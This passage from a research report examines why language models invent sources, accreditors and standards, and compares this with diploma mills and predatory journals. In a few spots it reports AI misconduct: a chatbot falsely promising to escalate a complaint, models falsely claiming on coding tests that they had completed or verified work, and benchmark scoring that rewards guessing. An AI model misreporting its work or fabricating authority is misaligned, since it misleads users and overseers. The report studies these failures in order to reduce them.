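| SSRN (working papers in social science, law and the humanities) | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles, 10% sample) | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

About one reference in 50 on SSRN was invented, compared with about one in 250 on arXiv. Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 invented references across the four archives in 2025. Their data end in August, and the annual figure assumes that the trend continued to December. They consider the estimate conservative because they checked only whether each title exists, so a real paper cited for a claim it does not contain would not be counted.

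Because the estimate is a difference between two rates, it cannot identify which references make up the 146,932. The same excess could appear if researchers had begun to cite more material that the databases do not cover. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because papers whose abstracts showed more linguistic signs of AI assistance also had more unmatched references. The same pattern held across the subfields of arXiv, with a correlation of 0.44.

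Most papers with invented references have largely genuine reference lists. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A reader who looked up two or three entries would usually find them and might well trust the rest.

Researchers whose papers contained invented references tended to be less experienced. Zhao and colleagues compared last authors by how much they had published by 2022. On arXiv, those with invented references in their papers had published 62% less than comparable authors, and on SSRN 73% less. Invented references were also more common in papers with one author or a small team. Newcomers may know the literature less well and have fewer colleagues to notice a strange title.

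The invented references tend to credit eminent people. Zhao and colleagues compared the names on invented references in arXiv papers with those on genuine references from the same month and field. The names on invented references were 22% less likely to belong to a researcher with a publication record. The researchers they did match had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in genuine references. Male names were also overrepresented, by 6.4 percentage points. Such references give the false impression that a well-known scholar's work supports the text, and most readers have little reason to question it.

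The rates of invented references in published papers are far below the roughly 17% that Naser's data suggest for references straight from a model. This is expected, since researchers still find most of their references in other ways and presumably catch some of the inventions. Archive moderators and journal peer reviewers remove only a minority of invented references.

### Reports written for governments

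No comparable audit covers government reports, so the evidence comes from individual cases. In the best known, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars to review the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited real academics with works they had never written. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee and disclosed in a corrected version that it had used an OpenAI model.

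A few weeks later, The Independent, a news site in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, found that a health workforce plan cited papers that do not exist. The province had paid Deloitte nearly 1.6 million Canadian dollars for the plan. Deloitte stood by the plan's recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a small number of the citations.

The United States government had a similar embarrassment in May 2025, which Zhao and colleagues also mention. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that several studies cited in the Make America Healthy Again commission's report on children's health did not exist. One was a paper on adolescent anxiety attributed to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who said she had not written it. The White House blamed formatting problems. Unlike Deloitte, it did not acknowledge using AI, so the origin of those references is less certain.

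In all three cases the false references named real experts, as we would expect from the arXiv data. This may be why they were discovered, since a real expert can deny having written something and a colleague can notice that a title is out of character. Nobody can do this for an invented author, so the known cases are a poor guide to the total. Zhao and colleagues expect invented sources to be more common in government reports, legal filings and company documents than in science, because these fields have no comparable citation indexes. This is plausible, but they have not measured it.

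### What developers report about newer models

Most of the models in these studies are small or old. The main evidence on stronger models comes from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model before release. The cards show improvement, but they rarely report invented sources separately from other errors.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI checked whether Astra made any factual error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better on both measures than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose hard cases and warns against reading the results as error rates in ordinary use. Neither measure separates invented institutes from other factual errors, such as wrong dates.

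Two of OpenAI's other tests are relevant to invented procedures, such as ChatGPT's false promise to escalate Allan Brooks's complaint. One used coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty and counted misleading statements, including false reports that the model had completed or verified something. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made them about four times as often as Astra. The other gave the model a task that normally requires a web search but did not provide a working search tool. Sol failed to mention the problem about ten times as often as Astra.

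*Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026), a press article, cites the system card's finding that Opus 4.7 pushed back on false premises 77.2% of the time. This figure is closer to what PhantomBench measures, but the comparison is loose because a false premise need not involve a non-existent body. The article also quotes OpenAI's figures for answers that contain incorrect information, which were up to 5.8% with web browsing and 10.9% without it.

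Anthropic says hallucination is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, compared with Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, reports the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty. The system card's honesty tests include resistance to false premises.

A model can know a lot and still guess when it does not know the answer. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, but only 15th on a measure of how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining or admitting ignorance. Greater knowledge helps with most questions, but it helps much less when the question is about an organisation that does not exist, because the only right answer is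 to say that one cannot confirm it.

### Accreditors and standards bodies

PhantomBench draws on 17 source categories, including conferences, holidays, elections and legal terms, but none for accreditors or standards bodies. The nearest category in HalluLens is businesses. Naser counted only scholarly references, as did Zhao and colleagues. None of these studies therefore measures how often a model accepts or invents an accreditor, a technical standard or a professional guideline, so any estimate has to come from neighbouring categories. When asked what an invented conference was, the small open models answered as if it were real about 31% of the time, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to accept an invented accreditor much less often. But this is an analogy, and current models with web search would probably do better.

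A direct test would not be hard to build. Jung and Gonen designed their method to work with any starting list of names, and accreditors' names suit it because they reuse a small stock of phrases such as "Accreditation Council for". A researcher could recombine the names on the Department of Education's list and check the new names against both the registers and the web. The web search would be needed because some of the new names might belong to accreditation mills, which exist but lack recognition.

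## Why models describe bodies and standards that do not exist

### Names that follow a pattern

The International Council for Machinery Lubrication is a real organisation that certifies people who maintain industrial machines. The International Council for Turbine Lubrication does not appear to exist, but a reader could not tell that from its name, which differs by only one word.

Institutions build their names from a small stock of parts, and a model learns those parts in pretraining because they help it predict text. Suppose there are 50 common openings, such as "International Council for" and "Accreditation Board of", and 400 subjects that can follow them, which makes 20,000 possible names. If 1,000 of these belong to real bodies, a model that had learned the pattern but none of the names would name a real body about once in 20 attempts. To do better, it has to memorize which combinations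 exist, because no rule determines which ones do.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a formal version of this argument. They compare producing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true, using a test set that is half true and half false. For a pretrained model, they prove that:

error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudging statements) − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − miscalibration

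Miscalibration here is the mismatch between the model's probabilities and its training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. The middle term is also small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a model can only guess whether a given birthday is true, it misjudges half of them, and the formula implies that it will be wrong nearly every time it states a birthday itself. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows rules. An institution's name follows rules too, but whether the institution exists is more like a birthday, a fact that rules don't predict.

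Models tend to make fewer errors about facts that are repeated in their training text. In the same simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in that text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models are probably prone to similar errors about a small accreditor that appears on a single web page. The theorem covers only pretrained models, though, and developers can later train a model to abstain.

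That later training doesn't always work. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chat assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude described a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, although that name doesn't fit the letters. One real answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain, a body for people who work in film and television.

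Some fabrications combine recognisable parts of real sources. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, traced a false reference from GPT-4.1 to its probable sources. Two of the authors' surnames, the start of the title and the name of the journal each came from a different genuine publication. Niimi then asked the model for 100 computer science references. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 pointed to real papers but had details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

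In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 reproduced references to papers more accurately the more citations the papers had, and almost word for word above roughly 1,200 citations. It recalled titles and first authors most easily. Journal names, volumes and page numbers took far more repetition, and it barely learned years of publication. If the same holds for standards, models may struggle to recall a reference such as ISO/IEC 22989:2022, which consists almost entirely of numbers and a year. However, Niimi tested only one model in one field, and used citation counts to estimate how often a paper occurs in training text that only OpenAI can see.

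A name that appears only once or twice in a model's training data gives the model little more information than a name that never appears. This may be why abstention on invented names closely tracked abstention on rare real names in PhantomBench. Jung and Gonen counted a name as rare if it occurred at most 15 times in their document collection. The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare names, for instance by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a typing error. On common names, they more often declined to give a date or place while assuming that the thing existed.

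That correlation of 0.78 shows that a model prone to describing invented things is usually also prone to answering questions about obscure real ones. It does not show that models treat the two groups alike, because it compares overall rates, not individual names. If every model abstained exactly half as often on rare names as on invented ones, the correlation would be perfect even though the models treated the two groups differently.

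People may also have little basis for telling invented names from real ones. When two fluent English speakers rated how plausible the names were, Jung and Gonen found no significant difference between the invented names and the rare real ones. The invented events and places seemed less specific, though, so vagueness may be a weak warning sign.

### Signals that a name is familiar

Models can, to some extent, distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of this inside Google's small Gemma 2 models by asking them about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate signals, to find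 signals that appeared almost exclusively for one group or the other. One responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another to the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these signals affect behaviour by altering them while the smaller chat model was asked 100 questions about unknown things. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they removed it, the model declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" signal had a smaller effect, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. The "unknown" signal seems to work partly by reducing how much later parts of the network attend to the name, which they must do to retrieve facts about it.

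The researchers found the signals with a tool trained on the pretrained model, yet the same signals controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that pretraining produces the sense of familiarity and later training teaches the model to decline to answer when familiarity is missing.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of internal features leads the model to reply that it lacks the information to answer. If the question names something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress this default and the model answers. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin did not suppress it, so the model declined to name his sport. When researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features, Claude answered that Batkin plays chess.

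The same thing can happen without interference if the model recognises a name but has little other information about it. Researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it credited him with a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known entity" features. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

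Invented standards could easily arise in this way. ISO and Microsoft are very familiar names, so a question about an ISO control might switch off the default even if that control never appeared in the model's training data. This would explain why models so often attribute invented documents to real bodies. But it is a conjecture, since neither team tested standards or accreditors, and familiar words do not always have this effect. The "unknown" signal in Gemma 2 also responded to "20 Angry Men", although only the number differs from the film title "12 Angry Men".

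A model can also get facts wrong about things it finds familiar. According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Adjusting the model's familiarity signals affected that false answer too.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why models answer even when such signals are present. They tested ten small models, comparing the scores each gave, just before replying, to the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of an abstention. In about 81% of random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the gap between the scores leaned further towards answering for the answerable question. But the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Parts of the network that promote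 answering tended to act early, while parts that promote abstention acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. They have a point, because a small classifier trained on activity in those parts of the network was correct 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own scores were, so the models contained useful information that their answers did not reflect. But most of the unanswerable questions either had no settled answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary facts. A model may have weaker evidence that a plausible name it has never seen is invented.

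According to the research on Claude, the model declines to answer by default, and familiarity suppresses that default. Nguyen and colleagues instead describe an early tendency to answer that abstention fails to stop. These descriptions may both be right, because the studies used different models and questions.

Later training can also make a model worse at telling real things from made-up ones. *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) studied a method of training a finished chat model on artificial documents to give it a chosen belief or behaviour. After this training, Qwen3-14B's estimate of the chance that the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, was real rose from 3% to 53%, although the documents had nothing to do with the company. Across many names, the average gap between the model's belief in real things and in made-up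 ones fell from 87.4 to 31.4 percentage points.

The damage was much smaller when Nutter and colleagues trained the pretrained model instead and then added the resulting changes to the chat model. These deliberate experiments show that training can make a model more credulous about institutions even when the training data contains nothing about them, but they don't show that the training behind commercial assistants has the same effect.

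### Questions that assume a thing exists

When people ask a chatbot about an institution, they usually assume it exists and ask what it requires or how to join it. The small models in PhantomBench accepted invented names about twice as often when asked what the names meant as when asked whether they existed. The wording matters much more for some other models. The table shows how often each model failed to abstain, as a percentage of questions about 1,060 invented technical terms.

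| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning setting | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, rarely confirmed that an invented term existed, but it usually gave a place of origin when asked for one. It could evidently detect that something was wrong with the terms, but this did not carry over to the other questions. A likely reason is that web pages that include the question of when a term originated nearly always include the answer too, so a model trained to predict text learns to predict an answer.

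That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama abstained more reliably when asked for a date than when asked whether the term existed. Jung and Gonen suggest that the amount of freedom a question leaves also matters. Almost any plausible paragraph will serve as a definition, whereas a date has to be specific. They found that models also did badly when asked what an invented term was useful for or which things resembled it, which are both open-ended questions. But GPT-OSS doesn't fit this idea well, since it failed most often on places.

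Asking a model directly whether it knows something does not guarantee an accurate answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 to answer yes or no to whether it was sure it knew a particular player or film. It tended to answer yes even for those it did not know.

A user can also assume that a body or standard exists without naming it. Someone who asks which ISO standard covers storing homemade cheese assumes that one does, and the model has to supply a number to give the kind of answer requested. Naser's instruction to list at least eight papers worked in much the same way.

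### Scores that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine scored answers this way. The tenth could give partial credit for "I don't know".

Suppose such a test asks for the number of the international standard on batch control, which is IEC 61512. A model gives 61512 a probability of 0.6 and spreads the rest over nearby numbers such as 61511 and 61513. Its expected score is 0.6 if it answers 61512 and 0 if it abstains. Even a guess with a 2% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.02. Under this scoring, a guess never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever it has any chance of being right.

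To change this, Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The instructions would tell the model about the penalty. If *p* is the probability that its answer is right, then:

expected score for answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Abstaining still scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score only if this expression is above 0. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) turns that condition into *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Both sides contain −*pt*, which cancels and leaves *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above the threshold.

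The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | 2% confident | 60% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.96 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.92 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.80 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

The model that is 60% confident about IEC 61512 should answer if an error costs one point and abstain if it costs three. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3, as in the 2026 version.)

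Existing scores favour models that guess. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, more than three quarters of the answers from OpenAI's o4-mini were wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. But o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen it.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so it would look worse under the usual scoring. When the instructions stated a penalty for wrong answers, the remedy improved every model's score. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

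### Objections to the guessing account

The argument works best for a real standard whose number the model has only partly learned. If someone asks what an imaginary council requires, every description of it is wrong, so a guess scores no better than an abstention. A grader that accepted "no such council exists" as the right answer would even favour a model that did not guess. The formula describes a more direct incentive, whereas tests can encourage this kind of invention only indirectly, by rewarding a habit of answering that carries over to questions without an answer. That seems plausible, since a model often cannot tell the two kinds of question apart.

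*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) raises the further difficulty that random guesses rarely succeed on open questions. A random answer to a multiple-choice question has a decent chance of being right, but a random five-digit standard number has almost none, so guessing helps a model's score only if the model has some real information about the answer. The paper also distinguishes using a test to choose between finished models from using it to train them, since only training on a test's scores changes a model's parameters directly. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers nevertheless optimise for these scores throughout development, including when they select data and algorithms. That is probably true, but it doesn't show how much of any model's guessing comes from test scores.

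Neither paper has tested this by training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Vempala, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The 2026 experiment changed the instructions given to finished models, not their training.

A more radical objection is that better scoring cannot solve the problem. According to *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a language model has no way to detect that it lacks a basis for an answer, so even an abstention is just another pattern learned from text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does well-formed sums and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This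 program would never hallucinate, but it would not be very useful.

Models' familiarity signals carry some information about what they don't know, which counts against the stronger form of this objection. But those signals track what a model has learned, not what exists. A model that declined every unfamiliar name would invent fewer institutions, but it would also refuse to discuss many small, genuine ones. Better scoring can change how often a model guesses, but telling an obscure accreditor from an imaginary one requires a source outside the model. Kalai and colleagues point out that even with a search tool, ordinary scoring rewards guessing when the search is inconclusive.

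None of this explains why a model cites an authority that nobody asked for. MiniMax-M3 could have described the non-existent package without crediting it to Microsoft. A test that checked only whether the code worked would not have rewarded the attribution, but a grader that prefers answers with impressive backing might have.

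## How fake accreditors and predatory journals imitate recognition

Diploma mills cite fake accreditors because employers and licensing boards ask whether a college is accredited, and a business that sells degrees cannot truthfully say yes. It is less clear why a language model cites an authority that nobody asked for, and explanations are partly guesswork.

The GI Bill of 1944 paid for the education of Second World War veterans, and degree mills grew quickly to collect the money. When Congress wrote a similar law for veterans of the Korean War, it required colleges to meet standards set by accreditors. Fake accreditors then multiplied. According to JRCERT's *Degree Mills*, a guide that an accreditor of radiography courses reprinted from CHEA, the requirement helped to reduce fraud but created a "companion problem", the bogus accrediting organisation.

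### A circle of websites

The owners of a diploma mill can buy approval from an accreditation mill or set up their own accreditor, which takes little more than a second website. Belford University and Belford High School, which sold diplomas online, named the Universal Council for Online Education Accreditation as one of their accreditors and the International Accreditation Agency for Online Universities as the other. In *Diploma Mills*, Park and Craddock (2017) describe both accreditors as fraudulent and add that the companies behind bogus schools often run the accreditation mills too, partly because an accreditor can also bring in money.

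A fake accreditor needs a list of members, and a list with only one unknown college would look odd. CHEA warns that some accreditation mills list institutions without their knowledge. In *How to Identify Diploma Mills and Axact Websites* (2020), Allen Ezell, a former FBI agent who spent years investigating diploma mills, describes fake accreditors that claim to have accredited a long list of legitimate schools, which visitors can search by state. The page looks like a register, although the fake accreditor maintains it, and visitors who look up a university they know will find it there.

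The school's website then displays a certificate and links to the accreditor's website, which confirms that the school is a member and links back to it. Both sites have the same owner, so an employer who follows the links never reaches a body with less to gain from the answer, as they would at each step of the genuine chain.

A careful visitor may still ask who vouches for the accreditor. Some accreditation mills falsely claim recognition from the Department of Education or CHEA. According to JRCERT, others insert their own names into lists of legitimate accreditors. Mills may also use the name of a well-known organisation that does not accredit anyone. INQAAHE's *Degree Mills and Accreditation Mills* (2011), a course text from an international network of quality-assurance agencies, reports that some have advertised with the name or logo of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education.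 UNESCO advises caution about any provider that claims UNESCO accreditation or recognition.

Fake schools also tend to claim too many accreditors. Ezell notes that a legitimate school usually has one, whereas the schools he studied typically claimed four, and Mount William University claimed more than 20. Having several accreditors is a weaker warning sign than it seems, because a large genuine university may hold separate accreditation for its law, nursing and engineering programmes.

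### Axact

American prosecutors and The New York Times attributed the best documented network of this kind to Axact, a software company in Karachi. The Times published its investigation in May 2015, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran a shortened version, *Pakistani firm is at center of vast fake degree scam*. The investigation linked at least 370 websites to Axact, which employed more than 2,000 people. Many of the sites were for universities and high schools with names such as Barkley, Columbiana and Mount Lincoln. Former employees said that actors played the professors and students in the promotional videos.

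The schools appeared independent, but many linked to the same fictitious accreditors and used identical graphics and blocks of code. Most of their traffic passed through two servers run by companies registered in Cyprus and Latvia. The network also included recruitment agencies, a law firm and search portals for prospective students. Aboard the Democracy Train's *Tracking Axact's Websites*, which reposts part of the newspaper's list of sites, explains that the dummy accreditors were there to "put potential customers at ease".

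Axact's agents also used false authority to get more money from people who had already paid. Mohan, a junior accountant in Abu Dhabi, paid $3,300 for what he thought was an 18-month master's course at Grant Town University. He received a cheap tablet with no coursework on it. A caller who said he worked for the U.S. Embassy then berated him for lacking an English qualification, and Mohan paid $7,500 to another Axact site to get one. The same man later sold him a State Department authentication certificate for another $7,500. Another caller, supposedly from the UAE government, warned that he might be deported unless he had the degree legalised, and Mohan agreed to pay $18,000 in instalments. Axact eventually refunded $31,300 after a former employee helped him negotiate.

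Estimates of Axact's size vary widely. Ezell attributes more than 4,000 websites and about 8 million fraudulent diplomas to it. Inside Higher Ed reported that American prosecutors described a scheme that took at least about $140 million from tens of thousands of people. Dividing $140 million by 8 million diplomas gives less than $18 per diploma, which is hard to reconcile with what Mohan paid. Ezell's total looks far too high, even considering that the prosecutors' figure is a minimum and that he wrote three years later.

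The U.S. case against Umair Hamid, an Axact executive, moved quickly. Prosecutors charged him in December 2016. The following April, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced in *Pakistani Man Pleads Guilty In Axact Diploma Mill Scam* that he had admitted conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The court sentenced him to 21 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $5,303,020, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper.

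Pakistan's courts took much longer and reached conflicting results. In October 2016 a judge in Islamabad acquitted Axact's chief executive, Shoaib Ahmed Shaikh, and 27 associates. The judge lost his post for taking a bribe, and the Islamabad High Court ordered a retrial (Dawn, *IHC overturns Axact chief’s acquittal in fake degrees case*). In July 2018 the retrial court convicted Shaikh and 22 others. Dawn's *IHC suspends Shoaib Shaikh's sentence in fake degree case* (2018) puts his sentence at 20 years, while The News puts it at seven. Both could be right if he was to serve several terms concurrently. That October the High Court suspended the sentence while he appealed.

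A separate prosecution in Karachi accused Axact's managers of selling bogus degrees and setting up non-existent accreditors to make the degrees appear genuine. The case failed in March 2023, when the Sindh High Court acquitted Shaikh and two directors, whom Dawn names as Atif Hussain and Mohammad Rizwan. The judge, Sial (2023), recorded that the state had given up 64 of its 91 witnesses. Three recipients of the disputed degrees testified, but none implicated the company. The lead investigator told the court that he had found no incriminating evidence.

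Axact has denied wrongdoing from the start, and the Karachi acquittal counts in Shaikh's favour, but it is much weaker evidence that the accreditors were real. Sial thought that reluctant witnesses and foreign authorities had hampered the investigation. Such difficulties are to be expected when the company is in Pakistan, the customers are in Abu Dhabi or Michigan, and the supposed campus is in America. Park and Craddock point out that education authorities generally have no way to deal with a school that claims to be in one country and operates from another.

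### Names, documents, addresses and web domains

A fake name works best if it is close to a real one. The "United States Higher Learning Commission" in Ezell's list of warning signs resembles the Higher Learning Commission, a genuine accreditor in Chicago. Fake accreditors also favour words such as "global", "international" and "national". Real institutions use the same words, so the words alone aren't enough to identify a fake.

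Ezell's table of fake schools includes Standford University, the University of Tulane and a Mississippi State University that has the same name as the real one but uses a .com address. In Kenya, a training centre led students to expect certificates from Oxford and Cambridge. INQAAHE quotes a newspaper report that the centre's actual partners were the Oxford Association of Management and the Cambridge Association of Managers, which had no working relationship with either university. The Irish International University rented rooms at Oxford and Cambridge for its graduation ceremonies.

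Some of the documents that mills display are genuine but irrelevant. Ezell found mills presenting a certificate of incorporation as authority to grant degrees, though it shows only that someone registered a company. Others displayed certificates for ISO 9002, a former quality management standard unrelated to academic merit. Mohan bought a State Department authentication, but even a real one would confirm only the signature or seal on a document.

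Fake schools can also easily disguise their locations. They can list a rented private mailbox as a numbered "Suite" or "Floor", and several Axact schools presented a photograph of Columbia University's Butler Library as their campus. Moving abroad can also help a weak institution escape the rules. Greenwich University, unrelated to the English university of that name, failed to obtain American accreditation in Hawaii and moved to an Australian island. INQAAHE reports that reviewers judged its degree roughly equal to the first year of a three-year Australian one. Greenwich did teach something, so it was more a poor university than a fictitious one, and Australia tightened its rules to close the loophole.

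Even a .edu web address doesn't guarantee that a school is accredited. Since 2001 only institutions with recognised accreditation have been able to register one, but existing holders kept theirs. Park and Craddock cite a 2015 estimate by George Gollin, a physicist on CHEA's board, that about 2,400 of some 7,000 .edu addresses belonged to organisations that would no longer qualify. One belonged to a firehouse and dozens to diploma mills. According to Ezell, Axact bought the websites of older schools for their .edu addresses, then gave new fake schools names with the same initials. Axact also used .education and .university, which sound just as official but are open to anyone.

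### Federal employees and the name "Hamilton"

Robert Cramer's team at the General Accounting Office, which audits the American government for Congress, asked four unaccredited schools how many of their students worked for the government. Cramer told the Senate in *Diploma Mills* (2004) that three schools supplied records, which identified 463 federal employees, 257 of them in the Department of Defense. Eight agencies also searched their personnel files and found 28 senior staff with degrees from unaccredited schools. Three of the interviewed managers had security clearances and emergency duties at the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons.

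Later accounts often distort the figure of 463 employees. According to JRCERT's guide, these employees received degrees, but Cramer described them only as students. INQAAHE wrongly dates the finding to 2008. Not all the schools were clearly diploma mills, either. The GAO's category ranged from schools that taught a standard curriculum to schools that sold degrees outright, and California Coast University, one of the three that supplied names, gained recognised accreditation in 2005.

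Cramer had good reason to think his figures for fake degrees were too low. Some personnel files recorded only a degree from "Hamilton", so nobody could tell whether the employee had attended Hamilton University, an unaccredited institution in Wyoming, or Hamilton College, a respected one in New York. One official received a bachelor's degree, a master's degree and a doctorate from Hamilton University within about a year, then took a senior post at the Department of Homeland Security.

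The schools also knew how to get around the payment rules. Federal agencies could pay for a degree only at an accredited institution, but they could pay for individual training courses elsewhere. An undercover investigator called three schools that charged a flat fee for a degree, and all three offered to divide the fee by the number of courses and bill it in parts. The GAO traced $169,470.74 in federal payments to two unaccredited schools.

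A worthless degree can help its holder earn a real one. An official at the Department of Transportation paid $3,500 and wrote three papers for a bachelor's degree from Kent College, an unaccredited school. He listed the degree when he applied for a master's course at an accredited university, which admitted him. He completed the course, so an employer who checked only his latest degree would have found nothing wrong.

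### Recognised bodies that approved fake schools

Cramer's team also tried to get official approval for a school they had invented, the Y'Hica Institute for the Visual Arts in London. They gave it a website, a telephone number, a post office box and an American consulting firm to represent it. In a second testimony, *Diploma Mills* (2004), Cramer reported that counterfeit documents were enough to persuade the Department of Education to certify Y'Hica for a federal student loan programme. The department later said that it had taken steps to fix the weaknesses.

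Recognised accreditors have made similar mistakes. In February 2020, USA Today reported that Reagan National University in South Dakota appeared to have no students, teachers or classrooms. It had been accredited by the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools, which the US Department of Education recognised at the time. An employer who checked would have found that the school was accredited and that its accreditor was recognised. The accreditor's recognition had already been in dispute for years because of its record with other colleges, and the Department ended it in 2022.

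In another case, immigration agents ran the University of Farmington in Michigan, which had no teachers or classes, as an undercover operation against visa fraud. At the government's request, a recognised accreditor, the Accrediting Commission of Career Schools and Colleges, listed the fake school as accredited. Students who enrolled could confirm its status in the places where the authorities tell people to look. Such cases are rare, and checking a register is still much better than trusting a seal, but a register can be wrong if the people who maintain it add false entries.

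### Invented metrics and borrowed editors

Predatory journals face much the same problem as diploma mills. Authors and their employers want evidence of peer review, so a journal that skips the review must display some other sign of quality.

Shamseer, Moher and colleagues (2017), in *Potential predatory and legitimate biomedical journals*, compared what different kinds of journals put on their websites. They took 397 journals from a list kept by Jeffrey Beall, the American librarian who coined the term "predatory", narrowed these to 156 biomedical titles and drew 100 at random. For comparison they chose 100 open access journals, which are free to read, and 100 established subscription journals. Excluding sites that no longer worked left 292 journals. One assessor recorded 56 features of each site. An audit of a tenth of the sample found discrepancies in 34 of those features, so a second assessor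 checked everything.

| What the website showed | Potentially predatory (93) | Open access (99) | Subscription (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Journal Impact Factor | 21 (22.6%) | 38 (38.4%) | 80 (80.0%) |
| Some other metric | 54 (58.1%) | 16 (16.2%) | 62 (62.0%) |
| The Index Copernicus Value | 31 (33.3%) | 3 (3.0%) | 0 |
| A name similar to another journal's | 51 (54.8%) | 17 (17.2%) | 22 (22.0%) |
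| Distorted or possibly unauthorised images | 59 (63.4%) | 5 (5.1%) | 1 (1.0%) |
| A statement that it uses peer review | 89 (95.7%) | 99 (100%) | 92 (92.0%) |

Predatory journals claimed an impact factor much less often than subscription journals did, perhaps because a false one is easy to expose. They relied more on substitute metrics, most commonly the Index Copernicus Value, a score that a Polish company issues and that Shamseer and colleagues call bogus. Nine journals displayed a "Global Impact Factor" and nine a "Scientific Journal Impact Factor", names that resemble the real metric's. The businesses that issue such scores give journals the appearance of outside recognition, as accreditation mills do for colleges.

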